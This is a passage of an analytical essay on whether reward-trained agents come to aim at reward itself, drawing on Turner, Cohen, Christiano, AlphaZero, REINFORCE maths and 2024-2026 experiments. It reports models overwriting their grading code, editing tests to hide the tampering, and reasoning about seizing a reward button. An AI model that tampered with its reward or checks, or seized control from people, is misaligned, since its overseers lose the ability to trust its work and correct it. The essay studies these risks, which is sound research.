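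Hibbard tested the idea on a toy environment with three hidden switches, which follow a fixed pattern except that at each step one of them has a 1% chance of breaking it. The agent sees two of the switches and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the state of the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite what it sees. Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the box, because it needs accurate observations to keep track of the pattern. If it overwrote them, the chance that it had missed a break would grow with each step, and the accuracy of its guesses would fall towards 50%.

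Ring and Orseau's goal agent, which judged success by its observations, did use the box. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states more generally that an agent whose score depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself, whereas a score that equals the received reward "strongly endorses" self-delusion.

Cohen replies that this solution works only in a known environment, for which people would have to write a perfect model by hand. Neither proposal requires this, because in both the agent learns its model. Everitt and colleagues require only that the reward function interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and that observations at least sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Their grid meets the second condition because the agent can remove the pictures from its lens. Keeping track of the real diamonds helps the model predict what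 the agent will see once the pictures are gone.

Even under these conditions, a narrower objection remains, because someone has to work out how the learned model represents diamonds. Everitt and colleagues point out that one model might record 90% confidence in a fact as the pair (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function written for one would reward the opposite behaviour in the other. Engineers could instead train the reward function on many labelled examples. But if people label the examples by looking at camera images, the labels fit "diamonds in the goal area" and "diamonds in the picture" equally well, just as the magic-box agent's rewards fitted both the box and the camera.

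Hibbard acknowledged this difficulty. His agent's instructions have to describe something, such as "the switch you cannot see" or a particular man's health, and the description may match nothing in the model or several things. He gave examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he adds that an agent with a bad model has more immediate problems. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair.

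How hard the function is to write depends on how much the designers know about the environment. Hibbard distinguishes three cases. If they know nothing about the environment, the method cannot work. In the physical world, they know enough to describe what the agent should look for. In the third case, which he illustrates with chess, they know everything and can write the model themselves.

### AlphaZero

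AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program. AlphaZero was trained on reward and also plans with a reward function it contains, so it shows how that combination behaves outside a toy grid.

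AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result. The search explores many possible continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to high values so far and have not been tried often. When a continuation stops before the game is over, the search uses the network's estimate. When it reaches the end of a game, the search uses the exact result given by the rules, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program averages the values for each move and usually plays the move it has explored most. During training it plays against itself, and the network learns to predict both the results and the search's choices.

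The search can correct the network's estimates. Suppose the network gives +0.6 to a position in which AlphaZero has just captured a queen, but the opponent can reply with a forced checkmate. After ten visits that use this estimate, the capture has an average value of +0.6. If the search then finds the mate and the next 90 visits end in a loss, the average falls to (10 × 0.6 − 90)/100 = −0.84, and AlphaZero plays a different move.

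In the discussion of Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one participant used such corrections to argue that AlphaZero clearly aims at reward. With enough search, it would follow every possible game to its end and score the result by the rules, which would correct any error in the network's estimates. On this view, the network stores shortcuts for a calculation that aims at reward. The participant also noted that Go and chess programs of this type give up territory or pieces when ahead to make the win safer, because a bigger margin of victory earns no extra reward.

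Turner disagreed. He accepted that a system would optimise reward if most of its power came from searching directly on the reward. But AlphaZero mostly searches on a learned estimate, and training that estimate on reward need not make the whole system pursue reward. The system might instead pursue something that had correlated with reward in the past, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger".

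How far AlphaZero is from the participant's limit depends on how much it can search. Silver and colleagues report that it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, or 4.8 million in the minute it had for each move. If each position allows about 30 moves, that isn't enough to cover every continuation five moves deep. AlphaZero looks much further ahead by following only the promising lines, but in the middle of a game most of those lines still end in an estimate of the result. A tendency to overvalue capturing pieces could therefore survive in its play, as Turner says. It would weaken near the end of the game, or if AlphaZero had more time to search.

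The participant's argument holds in the limit, and Turner's caution applies to the program that plays the games. Neither point settles whether AlphaZero aims at winning or at reward. Turner lists winning among the things that only correlated with reward, but AlphaZero's reward is calculated from the final position, so winning and reward always occur together in ordinary games.

We can separate the function AlphaZero's search uses from the results recorded for training by imagining that an engineer changes only one of them. Suppose the engineer alters the training records so that every game counts as +1, but leaves the rules inside the search alone. A fully trained AlphaZero would still try to win, since its search would still score a checkmate against it as −1. If it resumed training on the false records, its estimates would drift towards +1 for every position and its play would get worse,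 but it would never have chosen a move to bring this about. Suppose instead that the engineer changes the rule inside the search so that losing scores +1. AlphaZero would then try to lose wherever the search could reach the end of the game. Like the current-function agent, it follows the function its search uses rather than the results recorded for training.

### Perfect play inside the program

Even if AlphaZero maximised reward completely, it would not try to seize its computer. With unlimited search it would play perfect chess. It can choose only legal moves, and its search covers only sequences of board positions, which don't include an engineer, a power cable or the memory that stores the result. Premise 1 would hold in full, and Premise 2 would hold only in the limited sense that the program represents how positions produce results. Premise 4 would fail, because no sequence of chess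 moves that the program can consider leads to control of the machine.

Cohen's chess-playing agent was a harder case, because it had to learn how its world worked and could in principle have suspected that a computer was keeping score. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, so it has no such question to investigate.

Its successor, MuZero, lacks this protection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero still plans by search, but searches with a learned model that predicts the reward and the next internal state after each action. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), AlphaZero takes the exact result of a finished game from the rules, whereas MuZero always uses the value its network predicts. More search would therefore bring MuZero closer to the best plan according to its own predictions, which may not be the best plan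 in the real game.

MuZero has also moved from the current-function agent's way of scoring futures towards the standard agent's. Its designers no longer give the search a rule for what counts as winning, and it learns to predict the results it will receive. This difference is harmless in Go, where there is nothing else for it to learn about. But a system of the same design with a camera, a robot arm and a reward that arrived through a cable could learn that its reward depends on the signal in the cable. AlphaZero is safe because its designers wrote the rules of a small, closed world by hand, which nobody can do for most useful work.

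### What a representation of reward adds

An agent may not need to represent its reward function to tamper with it, just as it can meet Turner's definition of a reward maximiser without representing reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive to tamper affects learning methods with and without a model of the world. On the grid, an agent without a model could push the word by chance, receive more reward and come to push it regularly. But if someone moved the word behind a wall, the agent might have to start learning again. An agent that represented the word's role could work out that pushing it would increase reward before ever touching it, and could then plan a route around the wall.

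A representation is just as useful to an agent that is not trying to tamper. The current-function agent in the experiment had no model for planning ahead. It learned separate estimates for collecting rocks and collecting diamonds, and checked the words to see which to maximise. Everitt and colleagues mention that it could push the word by accident and then switch to rocks. With a model, it could have foreseen the accident and walked around the word.

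Developers who found a representation of the reward function inside a trained network would therefore know that the network might be able to plan tampering, but not whether it would. They would also need to know how the network scores a future in which someone has moved the word and the goal area is full of rocks.

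## A robot trained by reward: does training produce a reward maximiser?

AlphaZero's designers programmed it to search, so we know that it compares moves by their expected results. The household robot has no built-in method of choosing actions. Its network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them until the robot reliably cleans the room. Premise 1 holds for this robot only if training produces a network that picks actions by their expected return.

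### How a reward changes the network

Policy-gradient methods, of which REINFORCE is the simplest, train a network by making rewarded actions more probable. The network assigns a probability to each available action, and the robot picks one at random according to those probabilities. At the end of the attempt, the algorithm calculates the change to each weight that would make the actions the robot took more probable, multiplies that change by the reward, and applies it.

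*Reward is not the optimization target* drew a comment from a reader who insisted that agents trained this way must optimise reward by definition. Turner replied with the formula:

∇J = E[R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here J is the expected return, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the network gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ. R is the total reward for the attempt, and E is the average over all the attempts the robot might make. ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights to increase whatever follows it. The algorithm can't compute this average exactly, so it estimates E from the attempts the robot makes.

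The estimate is crude. If the robot happens to spin round twice during a successful attempt, training makes spinning more probable too, and such accidental effects average out only over many attempts.

The algorithm does adjust the network towards higher expected return, but R appears in the formula only as a multiplier on the size of the change. The network doesn't receive R as an input, and the formula doesn't require it to predict R or use R to compare actions.

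### A button that the robot almost never presses

Suppose the robot has only two actions. Tidying earns a reward of 0.5 and pressing the button earns a reward of 1. The network outputs a score, or logit, for each action. If d is the button's score minus tidying's, the probability of pressing the button is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). We start the robot at p = 10⁻⁶, so d is about −13.8.

The expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5, and its slope with respect to d is

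0.5 × p × (1 − p) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷.

This is positive, so on average training pushes the robot towards the button, though extremely weakly. Individual attempts look quite different from the average:

| What the robot does | How often | Push on d |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies and receives 0.5 | 999,999 times in a million | −0.0000005 |
| Presses the button and receives 1 | Once in a million | +1 |

One press of the button pushes d two million times as hard as one round of tidying. If engineers applied that push in full, one press would multiply the probability of pressing the button by about 2.7.

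Engineers normally take smaller steps. With steps a tenth of full size, the robot would need about a million tries to press the button for the first time, which would take two years at one try a minute. It would need about 20 million tries, or nearly forty years, before it pressed the button half the time. Ten thousand simulated robots sharing one network could make 20 million tries in a day and a half, but only if the simulation included a working button.

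A robot that trains for 100,000 tries has a 90% chance of never pressing the button. If it never does, nothing in its training reflects the higher reward, which supports Turner. His opponents can answer that the average push favours the button however rarely the robot presses it, so the robot will find it given enough tries. How long this takes depends heavily on the starting point. From p = 0.01, the robot would reach even odds after about 2,200 tries. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of dependence on early exploration "rich-get-richer dynamics".

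Seizing control of the reward process from people would take more than one lucky action. If a takeover required twenty correct actions in a row and the robot had a one in ten chance of choosing each, it would succeed on average once in 10²⁰ tries. No training run would produce that sequence by chance. The agent would have to plan the takeover, and training would have to have given it a reason to do so without rewarding earlier takeovers.

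A robot that had learned to press the button would not necessarily be a reward maximiser either. REINFORCE would have made one movement more probable in one situation. If someone cut the wire, the robot might keep pressing until further training weakened the habit.

### Turner's argument

Turner argues that training by reward is unlikely to produce an agent that aims mainly at reward. He later added a note to the essay limiting its argument to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world.

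In Turner's example, someone eats a slice of pizza, and the brain's reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". The household robot's reward likewise strengthens whatever recognised the rubbish and moved the arm. In the original essay, Turner wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. A few months later he withdrew this as a general claim and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and shapes the network in doing so. The correction matters because a random network has no rubbish detector to reinforce. If training can build one from nothing, it might also build something that tracks reward.

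Turner next argues that reward can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot already has them. He asks why a half-trained robot in a blue room would think "if putting rubbish away leads to reward, move the arm" any more than "if putting rubbish away leads to the wall being blue, move the arm". This comparison understates the case for reward, because the wall stays blue whatever the robot does. Aiming for blue walls would give the robot no guidance, whereas aiming for reward would at least guide it towards the right actions. Turner's point still holds if we replace the blue wall with the aim of getting the rubbish into the bin, which would also guide the robot towards the right actions and concerns things it can see.

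The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy do not show that real training produces a reward maximiser, because they assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The two-action robot will eventually settle on the button if training never ends, but a real training run may end before that happens.

Another argument, from selection, is that training must favour agents that want reward because it keeps whatever earns the most reward. Turner imagines an agent that gets a reward if and only if it reaches a goal, which is the only red object around. Agents that want reward, want to reach the goal, or want to reach red objects would all do equally well, so training would give the reward maximiser no advantage.

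His last step concerns an agent that already has another aim and is clever enough to understand its own training. A robot that cares about tidying rubbish would foresee that pressing the button would train it to press again and tidy less, so it would leave the button alone. A policy-gradient robot is well placed to avoid the button, because its own probabilities decide what it tries. If it kept the chance of pressing at 10⁻¹², it would press about once in a trillion tries.

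This protection works only if the robot acquires the aim and the understanding before it encounters the button. Turner accepts this and advises engineers to keep the button away from the robot until it can foresee the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib. He also expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some degree, but less than they care about other things.

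In the discussion of Turner's essay, Jacob Cannell disputed the last step. Turner had described an agent that seeks raspberries and could enter a maze to get a blueberry worth a hundred times as much reward. He thought the agent might stay out to avoid becoming a blueberry-seeker. Cannell replied that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward, and that any sensible planning agent would get the blueberry. He expected EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, to do so.

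Cannell is probably right about EfficientZero, which compares plans by the reward it predicts, but its designers built in that comparison. A policy-gradient network may be able to predict the reward for the blueberry without using the prediction to choose, just as people can predict the pleasure of a drug they don't intend to take.

### When the reward is slightly wrong

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, raised a harder problem for Turner's selection argument. The argument depends on reward matching success at the task throughout training, but in practice the two differ slightly nearly all the time. Christiano expects that, in a system that understands the world well, a policy that chooses whatever will lead to reward would outperform one that tries to complete the task. Gradient descent, the method of small weight changes that REINFORCE uses,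 would then tend to select the reward-seeking policy.

Suppose that a tenth of the household rubbish lies behind the sofa, where the person with the button cannot see it. A robot that wants button presses can skip that rubbish and earn about 11% more reward than a robot that wants a clean room, which spends a tenth of its time on work that earns nothing. Any half-trained robot will sometimes miss the rubbish behind the sofa, so it can discover this advantage without stumbling on a rare action. The long odds in the two-action example therefore give no protection here.

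Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended a version of Turner's view, in which an agent may never come to aim at reward because it does not try everything. Christiano answered that this would require the reward to match the task perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Byrnes replied that an agent might come to like completing the task during early training, when reward and task completion rarely differ, and then deliberately avoid situations where they do. To Lukas Finnveden, this seemed plausible if the two differed only in extreme cases, such as seizing control of the reward, but less plausible if the agent could almost always get slightly more reward by working out what its human rater would like.

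The sofa example shows that training does not select equally for reward and for the intended task, but it does not show that the robot will want reward. REINFORCE could just as well produce a robot that aims to pick up rubbish only where the person can see it. That robot would also earn the extra 11%, but its aim would still be about rubbish. Each mistake in the reward allows a similar narrow rule. Aiming for reward would cover every mistake at once, so this aim becomes more plausible as the mistakes become more numerous and varied.

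Other participants argued about whether training could strengthen a weak desire for reward already present in the network. Wei Dai imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input, grows curious about the number and considers trying to raise it. If the agent decided not to try, training might change that decision, since trying would earn more reward. Quintin Pope objected that REINFORCE will not reward a decision the agent never tries, even if it would earn more. Matthew Gray replied that if some weight already controlled how hard the agent tried to get reward, the gradient should increase it.

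The formula settles part of this dispute. REINFORCE moves a weight only if changing that weight would have changed the probability of the actions the robot took. Let w be a weight that shifts the robot from wanting a clean room to wanting button presses. In a room without a sofa, both aims lead to the same actions, so REINFORCE leaves w unchanged however large the reward. In a room with a sofa, the aims lead to different actions, and training moves w towards button presses. Gray is therefore right where the two aims would lead to different actions that the robot sometimes takes, but Pope is right about actions it never takes.

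Turner added that the push also weakens when a simpler habit already earns the reward. An agent that always grabs a lollipop placed in front of it gains nothing from also wanting the reward for lollipops. The factor p × (1 − p) in the two-action example has the same effect, since it approaches zero when the robot is almost certain to take the rewarded action.

### People and evolution

Turner also appeals to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet it did not produce people who try to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. Turner uses this example only to refute the rule that selecting for something always produces an agent that aims at it, and it does refute that rule. It is much weaker evidence about what AI systems will aim at. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so they had no desire to copy their genes that selection could strengthen,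 whereas an AI system could have a concept of its reward while it is still in training.

The comparison with individual people is closer, because brains learn from reward signals. Turner thinks people acquire their values largely in this way and come to care about things like dogs rather than the signal. He acknowledges that some people do care strongly about the signal. Gray found the existence of heroin addicts more alarming than Turner did. Many people avoid heroin because others have warned them about it, and Gray doubted that this kind of protection would work for a superintelligence. Turner replied that an agent with almost any values would benefit from a warning about how a reward would change those values.

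In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen denies that people are relevant evidence, because reward is not the only source of their goals. He takes Turner and his collaborators to assume that the brain starts out random and gets all its goals from reinforcement. They had argued that the genome could hardly give people a fear of death directly, since it cannot contain information about where in a particular brain the concept of death will form. Cohen replies that genes evidently do produce such motivations, citing inborn sexual attraction.

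Whether this answer succeeds depends on how the inborn part of the brain works. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes one part of the brain that learns from experience, rather like a neural network with random starting weights, and another, mostly hardwired part that steers the learning. If the steering part only sent reward signals, people would be reward learners who mostly do not pursue reward, as Turner says. If it installed goals directly, Cohen would be right to set people aside. The article describes it as setting goals and priorities as well as sending reward signals, so we can't tell from human behaviour what reward would produce by itself.

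Philosophers have suggested another way a creature could learn from reward without aiming at it. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) compares reward signals to signals from the retina, which the brain uses to estimate how far away things are. The estimate is about distance, not the retina. On this view, a reward signal is evidence about how valuable something is, and the mind aims at the value. Someone who stimulated their own reward system would be creating misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and could discount it once they knew its source.

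This design is coherent, and it shows that learning from reward does not logically require wanting reward. The agent must, however, represent some value that the reward signals are evidence about. De Font-Reaulx argues that human minds have such a representation. REINFORCE does not guarantee that a robot's network would acquire one, and Cohen's magic-box agent could not learn from its rewards that they were evidence of anything further.

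### The bear and the coin

Bengio and colleagues expect that a capable AI could work out that it can write its own reward into memory, without having to stumble on the button. This could happen after training, even if people had watched the AI too closely for it to tamper during training. Their bear similarly takes the fish by force only once it is grown, when it has an opportunity it never had during training. They call tampering with the reward the "uniquely correct" way for the AI to generalise from its training.

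This reasoning is correct only for an agent that already judges its options by reward. The rules "do what the person asks" and "put a high number in memory" both fit everything in the AI's past. The second would bring more reward in future, but that is a reason to follow it only if the agent wants reward. Bengio and colleagues include this condition in their own account, describing the agent that draws the conclusion as "reward-motivated". They explain well why such an agent would tamper, but not why training would have made it reward-motivated.

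The bear example does not fill this gap, because the bear wanted fish before anyone trained it. If the household robot learned about computer memory, it would have a new way to get reward, but it would use that method only if doing so served an aim it already had.

But Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment in which training did not produce a reward maximiser. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin, which was always at the end of the level. The agent received a reward if and only if it got the coin. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned an aim that coincided with reward during training, as we would expect from Turner's red-object example, and it kept that aim when pursuing it no longer brought reward. However, the agent was far too simple to understand where its reward came from,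 and the claim about tampering concerns agents that do understand this.

The bear wants the fish, a visible thing that reliably comes just before the reward signal in its brain, rather than the signal itself. *Reward button alignment* predicts the same for an AI that plans with a model of the world and learns estimates of how good situations are. If programmers connect its reward to a button on the wall, the AI will generally want someone to press the button, much as an animal wants an addictive drug after a few doses.

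If someone secretly cut the wire, this AI might still want the button pressed, so the signal would not strictly be its goal. But it would have the same reason as a reward maximiser to seize the button and guard it. Premise 3 is therefore stricter than the argument needs, because an agent could be just as dangerous if it valued an event late in the chain that leads to reward, such as a button press or a high rating. Turner's reasons for doubting that training produces a desire for the signal itself apply less well to a button the robot can see.

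### Unfamiliar games

Bengio and colleagues do not explain why training would produce an agent that works out what its past successes had in common, but Cohen offers a reason. He imagines an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. It cannot know in advance what earns points. To do well, it has to notice when it receives reward, form ideas about what caused it, and act on the best of them. Cohen concludes that an agent which succeeds across a wide variety of tasks must be able to aim at reward deliberately.

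A simple game shows how strong this pressure can be. Each game lasts 50 rounds and has two doors, one of which, chosen at random at the start, gives 1 point every time, while the other gives none. An agent that ignores its reward averages 25 points. An agent that stays with a door that gives a point and leaves one that doesn't averages 49.5. REINFORCE would find the better strategy easily, because an agent choosing at random will often stay with the door that gives points. Turner had asked why a network would attend to reward any more than to the colour of the walls. In this game, a network that receives its reward as an input would do so because it almost doubles its score.

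Staying with a door that gives reward is still only a reflex, since the agent need not forecast its return or know why the door gives reward. More complicated games would require something closer to Premises 1 and 2, because the agent would have to guess how the scoring works and plan accordingly.

Cohen put the argument to his critics on Twitter. They replied that an agent could play as people do, starting with expectations about what counts as success and revising them for the game at hand. Cohen gave the same answer as he did about the monk, that an agent that uses reward to find out what counts as success, then pursues it, is optimising reward. His answer holds in an ordinary game, but not in one with a glitch that adds points without any progress. An agent that wants the score would use the glitch, while one that treats the score as evidence of what the game is about, as de Font-Reaulx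 describes, might ignore it.

Training on games without glitches would favour neither agent. If the games had glitches, training would favour the agent that wants the score, unless someone noticed it exploiting them and withheld the points. So whether Cohen's agent ends up valuing the signal depends on how often its training rewards exploiting the scoring.

Cohen then argues that an agent that has found aiming at reward effective in games should at least consider it in other tasks, and he expects the agent to find that it works there too. This step is less secure, because an agent that already has a good routine for tidying a room would gain very little by thinking about reward while tidying, and REINFORCE would barely strengthen the habit of doing so. Cohen grants that an agent that has only ever played chess could play superbly without trying to get reward as such. His argument is strongest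 for an agent that constantly meets new tasks and has no time to build a routine for each.

### How varied the training is

Turner raised the same possibility in *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2022. He wrote that if an agent trains on many kinds of task, solving mazes and writing sonnets could both strengthen its thinking about reward, while the skills specific to each task would improve only through that task. But he added that such training selects equally for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

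If training spreads 100,000 attempts evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, a habit that is useful in only one kind has about 100 chances to be strengthened, while a way of thinking that works in all of them can be strengthened whenever the agent uses it. *Physics of RL* explores this effect in a mathematical toy model, where reasoning about reward competes with behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. More varied training can let reward-seeking win even if it starts out very improbable. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires the variety of the training to grow by a roughly constant factor.

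One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that the result depends on whether learning in one environment carries over to others. If reasoning about reward in a maze doesn't make it more likely when writing a sonnet, reasoning about reward loses its advantage. The reader also noted that such reasoning might improve faster with practice, even if it worked badly at first. The model includes some chance of reward-seeking from the start, so it can explain how a rare way of thinking spreads, but not how a network first comes to have it.

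In the discussion of Turner's essay, Charlie Steiner proposed an experiment that people on either side of the disagreement could bet on. An agent learns a simple task near its starting point on a grid. Some distance away, an automatic system sets a row of buttons, and the pattern of buttons determines the reward. In 99% of attempts the system sets the pattern according to how well the agent did the task, and in the rest it sets a random pattern. The agent can walk over and change the buttons, but the rule that links patterns to rewards is not obvious.

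Steiner predicted that an agent trained purely by gradient descent would almost never learn to use the buttons if random changes usually led to very bad rewards. If random changes were fairly harmless, he expected a sizeable fraction of such agents to start playing with the buttons and gradually learn the good patterns. He thought that agents that plan with a model would often learn to use the buttons even when mistakes led to very bad rewards, and that agents built to explore difficult environments would do so even more reliably. Turner said he would make roughly similar predictions. He claimed that if the button is out of easy reach early on, then once the agent is clever enough to understand the button, it will no longer want to press it.

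According to these predictions, whether training produces a reward maximiser depends on the kind of agent and how it explores, which is also why Byrnes was reluctant to generalise about reward-trained agents. The household robot, which has one task and rarely touches its button, will probably end up aiming to tidy. A network that trains on thousands of unfamiliar tasks, sees its scores and sometimes gets extra reward from scoring mistakes is much more likely to end up aiming at reward, or something close to it.

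*Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* challenges sceptics to show that training can fail to use an ability that a network plainly has. To do this, they would take a pre-trained model that can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it would learn to approach purple ones instead. Most people, according to the essay, would expect this to be very hard. The coin experiment does not meet the challenge, because the coin was always at the end of the level, so recognising it earned the agent no extra reward. If a network could already predict what its grader would reward, and training regularly rewarded it for using that prediction, it would be surprising if the network did not learn to use it.

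Language models may be networks of this kind. Before anyone trains them by reward, they are trained on text that includes a great deal about rewards, tests and graders, so they may already have the thoughts that Turner's robot lacked. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse this case, and he later revised part of his argument because of it.

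## Language models that know they are graded: evidence from 2024 to 2026

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its network to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of books, websites and computer code. This text includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, programs that grade other programs, and years of argument about AI systems that seize their own reward. The model can therefore explain what a reward is and how someone might cheat a grader before it receives any reward itself.

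Premise 2 requires slightly more, because the agent needs a model of its own reward. A language model therefore also has to guess that it is in training and what the program scoring its answer will check. Pretraining supplies the general knowledge, and thousands of graded tasks give the model practice in applying it. The two-action robot learned to press its button far sooner when it started with a higher chance of pressing it. Pretraining could similarly make thoughts about reward more likely at the start of training, so that training reinforces them sooner.

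### The argument Turner withdrew

For this reason, Turner has since given up one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if training strengthened thoughts about reward early on, when the agent would not yet know what reward was. People seem to fit this pattern, since they grow attached to friends and hobbies long before they hear of the brain's reward system, but language models don't. Turner says he missed this because he was used to thinking about robots and did not yet understand language models well.

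He has two more reasons for thinking that reward-driven AI is more likely than he thought in 2022. Much of the text that models read portrays clever AIs as always trying to get reward, and a model that comes to see itself as a clever AI may act that way. Language models are also easier to steer than he expected, so a developer who wanted one to put reward first could probably just tell it to.

Turner still denies that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition, and still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them by accident. But he has lost a reason for thinking such an accident nearly impossible. His remaining case depends much more on what researchers observe in actual models.

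### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Turner disputes that cheating by language models proved him wrong, as many people concluded. He argues that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. One is reward optimisation, in which an AI tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. The other is specification gaming, such as copying the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner's prediction was about reward optimisation, and he considers the cheating seen so far to be almost entirely specification gaming.

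Turner defines reward optimisation by its motive, so it includes any action that an AI chooses because the action brings reward, whether or not the AI interferes with the grader. This definition is hard to apply because a model that copies out the expected answers might want the score, or might have picked up the habit without any thought of a score. Turner accepts that nobody can yet reliably tell the two apart. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AIs, or pursuing reward as a step towards something else.

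His two forecasts are more precise. The first will turn out wrong if someone publishes a credible demonstration of a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal with the task undone over the completed task without the reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
- This behaviour came from ordinary training. Nobody told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
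- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second forecast, about the cause of the behaviour, will be wrong only if someone meets the first set of conditions and also shows that training on text about badly behaved AI was not responsible. Researchers could show this by repeating the result in a model trained on no text about AI, by removing the stereotype and finding that the behaviour persists, or by tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

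These conditions are demanding, and the last one in the first forecast excludes a relevant case. A model might give its graders whatever they reward, against the wishes of its users and developers, without ever interfering with the grading. Such a model would not contradict Turner's forecast, even though it would largely meet Premises 1 to 3.

### How often models alter their own reward

The AI company Anthropic ran an early test of tampering. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a version of its model Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The model could earn reward at first by agreeing with a user's politics, and later by altering a checklist to hide that it had not done its work. The researchers then tested it on a task that gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. They never trained it on that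 task, so any tampering had to carry over from the milder cheating.

Turner cites this experiment in support of his view and says the model tampered in 8 of 33,000 trials. Denison and colleagues report tampering in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of those 45, the model also changed the tests that would have exposed its edit, and Turner's figure may come from this smaller group. A comparison model that had not gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials.

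Even the higher count supports Turner's claim that this model had no strong desire to control its reward. Premise 4 held because the model could edit the code, yet it nearly always left the code alone. But the experiment also counts slightly against him, because training that never rewarded tampering made it more common. Bengio and colleagues predict that an AI will generalise from familiar tricks to new ones in this way. However, they expect this to be the rule for a capable AI, and it was rare in this model, which is now very old.

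Later experiments produced tampering much more often by rewarding it directly. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for solving programming problems, but the model could overwrite the function that checked its answers. Without being prompted to cheat, it learned to do so in every observed run, within about 100 training steps, and then cheated 79% of the time in the test environment.

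This comes close to meeting Turner's first forecast. The rate is above 70%, the training was ordinary, and the model interfered with the checking, so the cheating was not pure specification gaming. But the result comes from a single kind of task, and the model never faced a clear choice between getting reward and doing the task. It may have learned only that putting certain code in a certain place tends to work, as the two-action robot could learn to press a button without wanting reward. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models learning several exploits this way, finding them by chance, receiving a reward and then repeating them.

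So the rate of tampering is weak evidence about Premises 1 and 3. A model can tamper often out of habit, and a model whose goal is reward may tamper rarely if it expects honest work to bring more reward. To distinguish the habit from the goal, researchers need to change the model's beliefs about its reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a reward-seeker as a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be the program that scores answers in training, a test, or a monitor that watches the model at work.

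A reward-seeker and a model that wants to help usually behave identically, because graders usually reward helpful work. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the model believe that its grader wanted something different from its users or developers. Stating this in the prompt did not work well, because capable models often suspected a test and chose whatever they thought the testers hoped to see. In one case, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

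The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by further training. They invented a world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one way of writing lists in Python code while users prefer another. A language model turned each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents described an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

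Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers compared their styles:

grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

If the first copy uses style A in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies use style A 90% of the time out of fixed habit, the gap is zero.

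An earlier version of the experiment failed because it instilled only one party's preference at a time. Models that learned that one authority liked a style tended to assume that the others liked it too, so a shift towards the grader's style could have been an attempt to please users. This explanation no longer works when users explicitly want the opposite.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think its training had not taken hold firmly, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

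### What changed during o3's training

The main subject was o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers used four checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training, all from a long stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at making the model more capable. This stretch came before any safety training.

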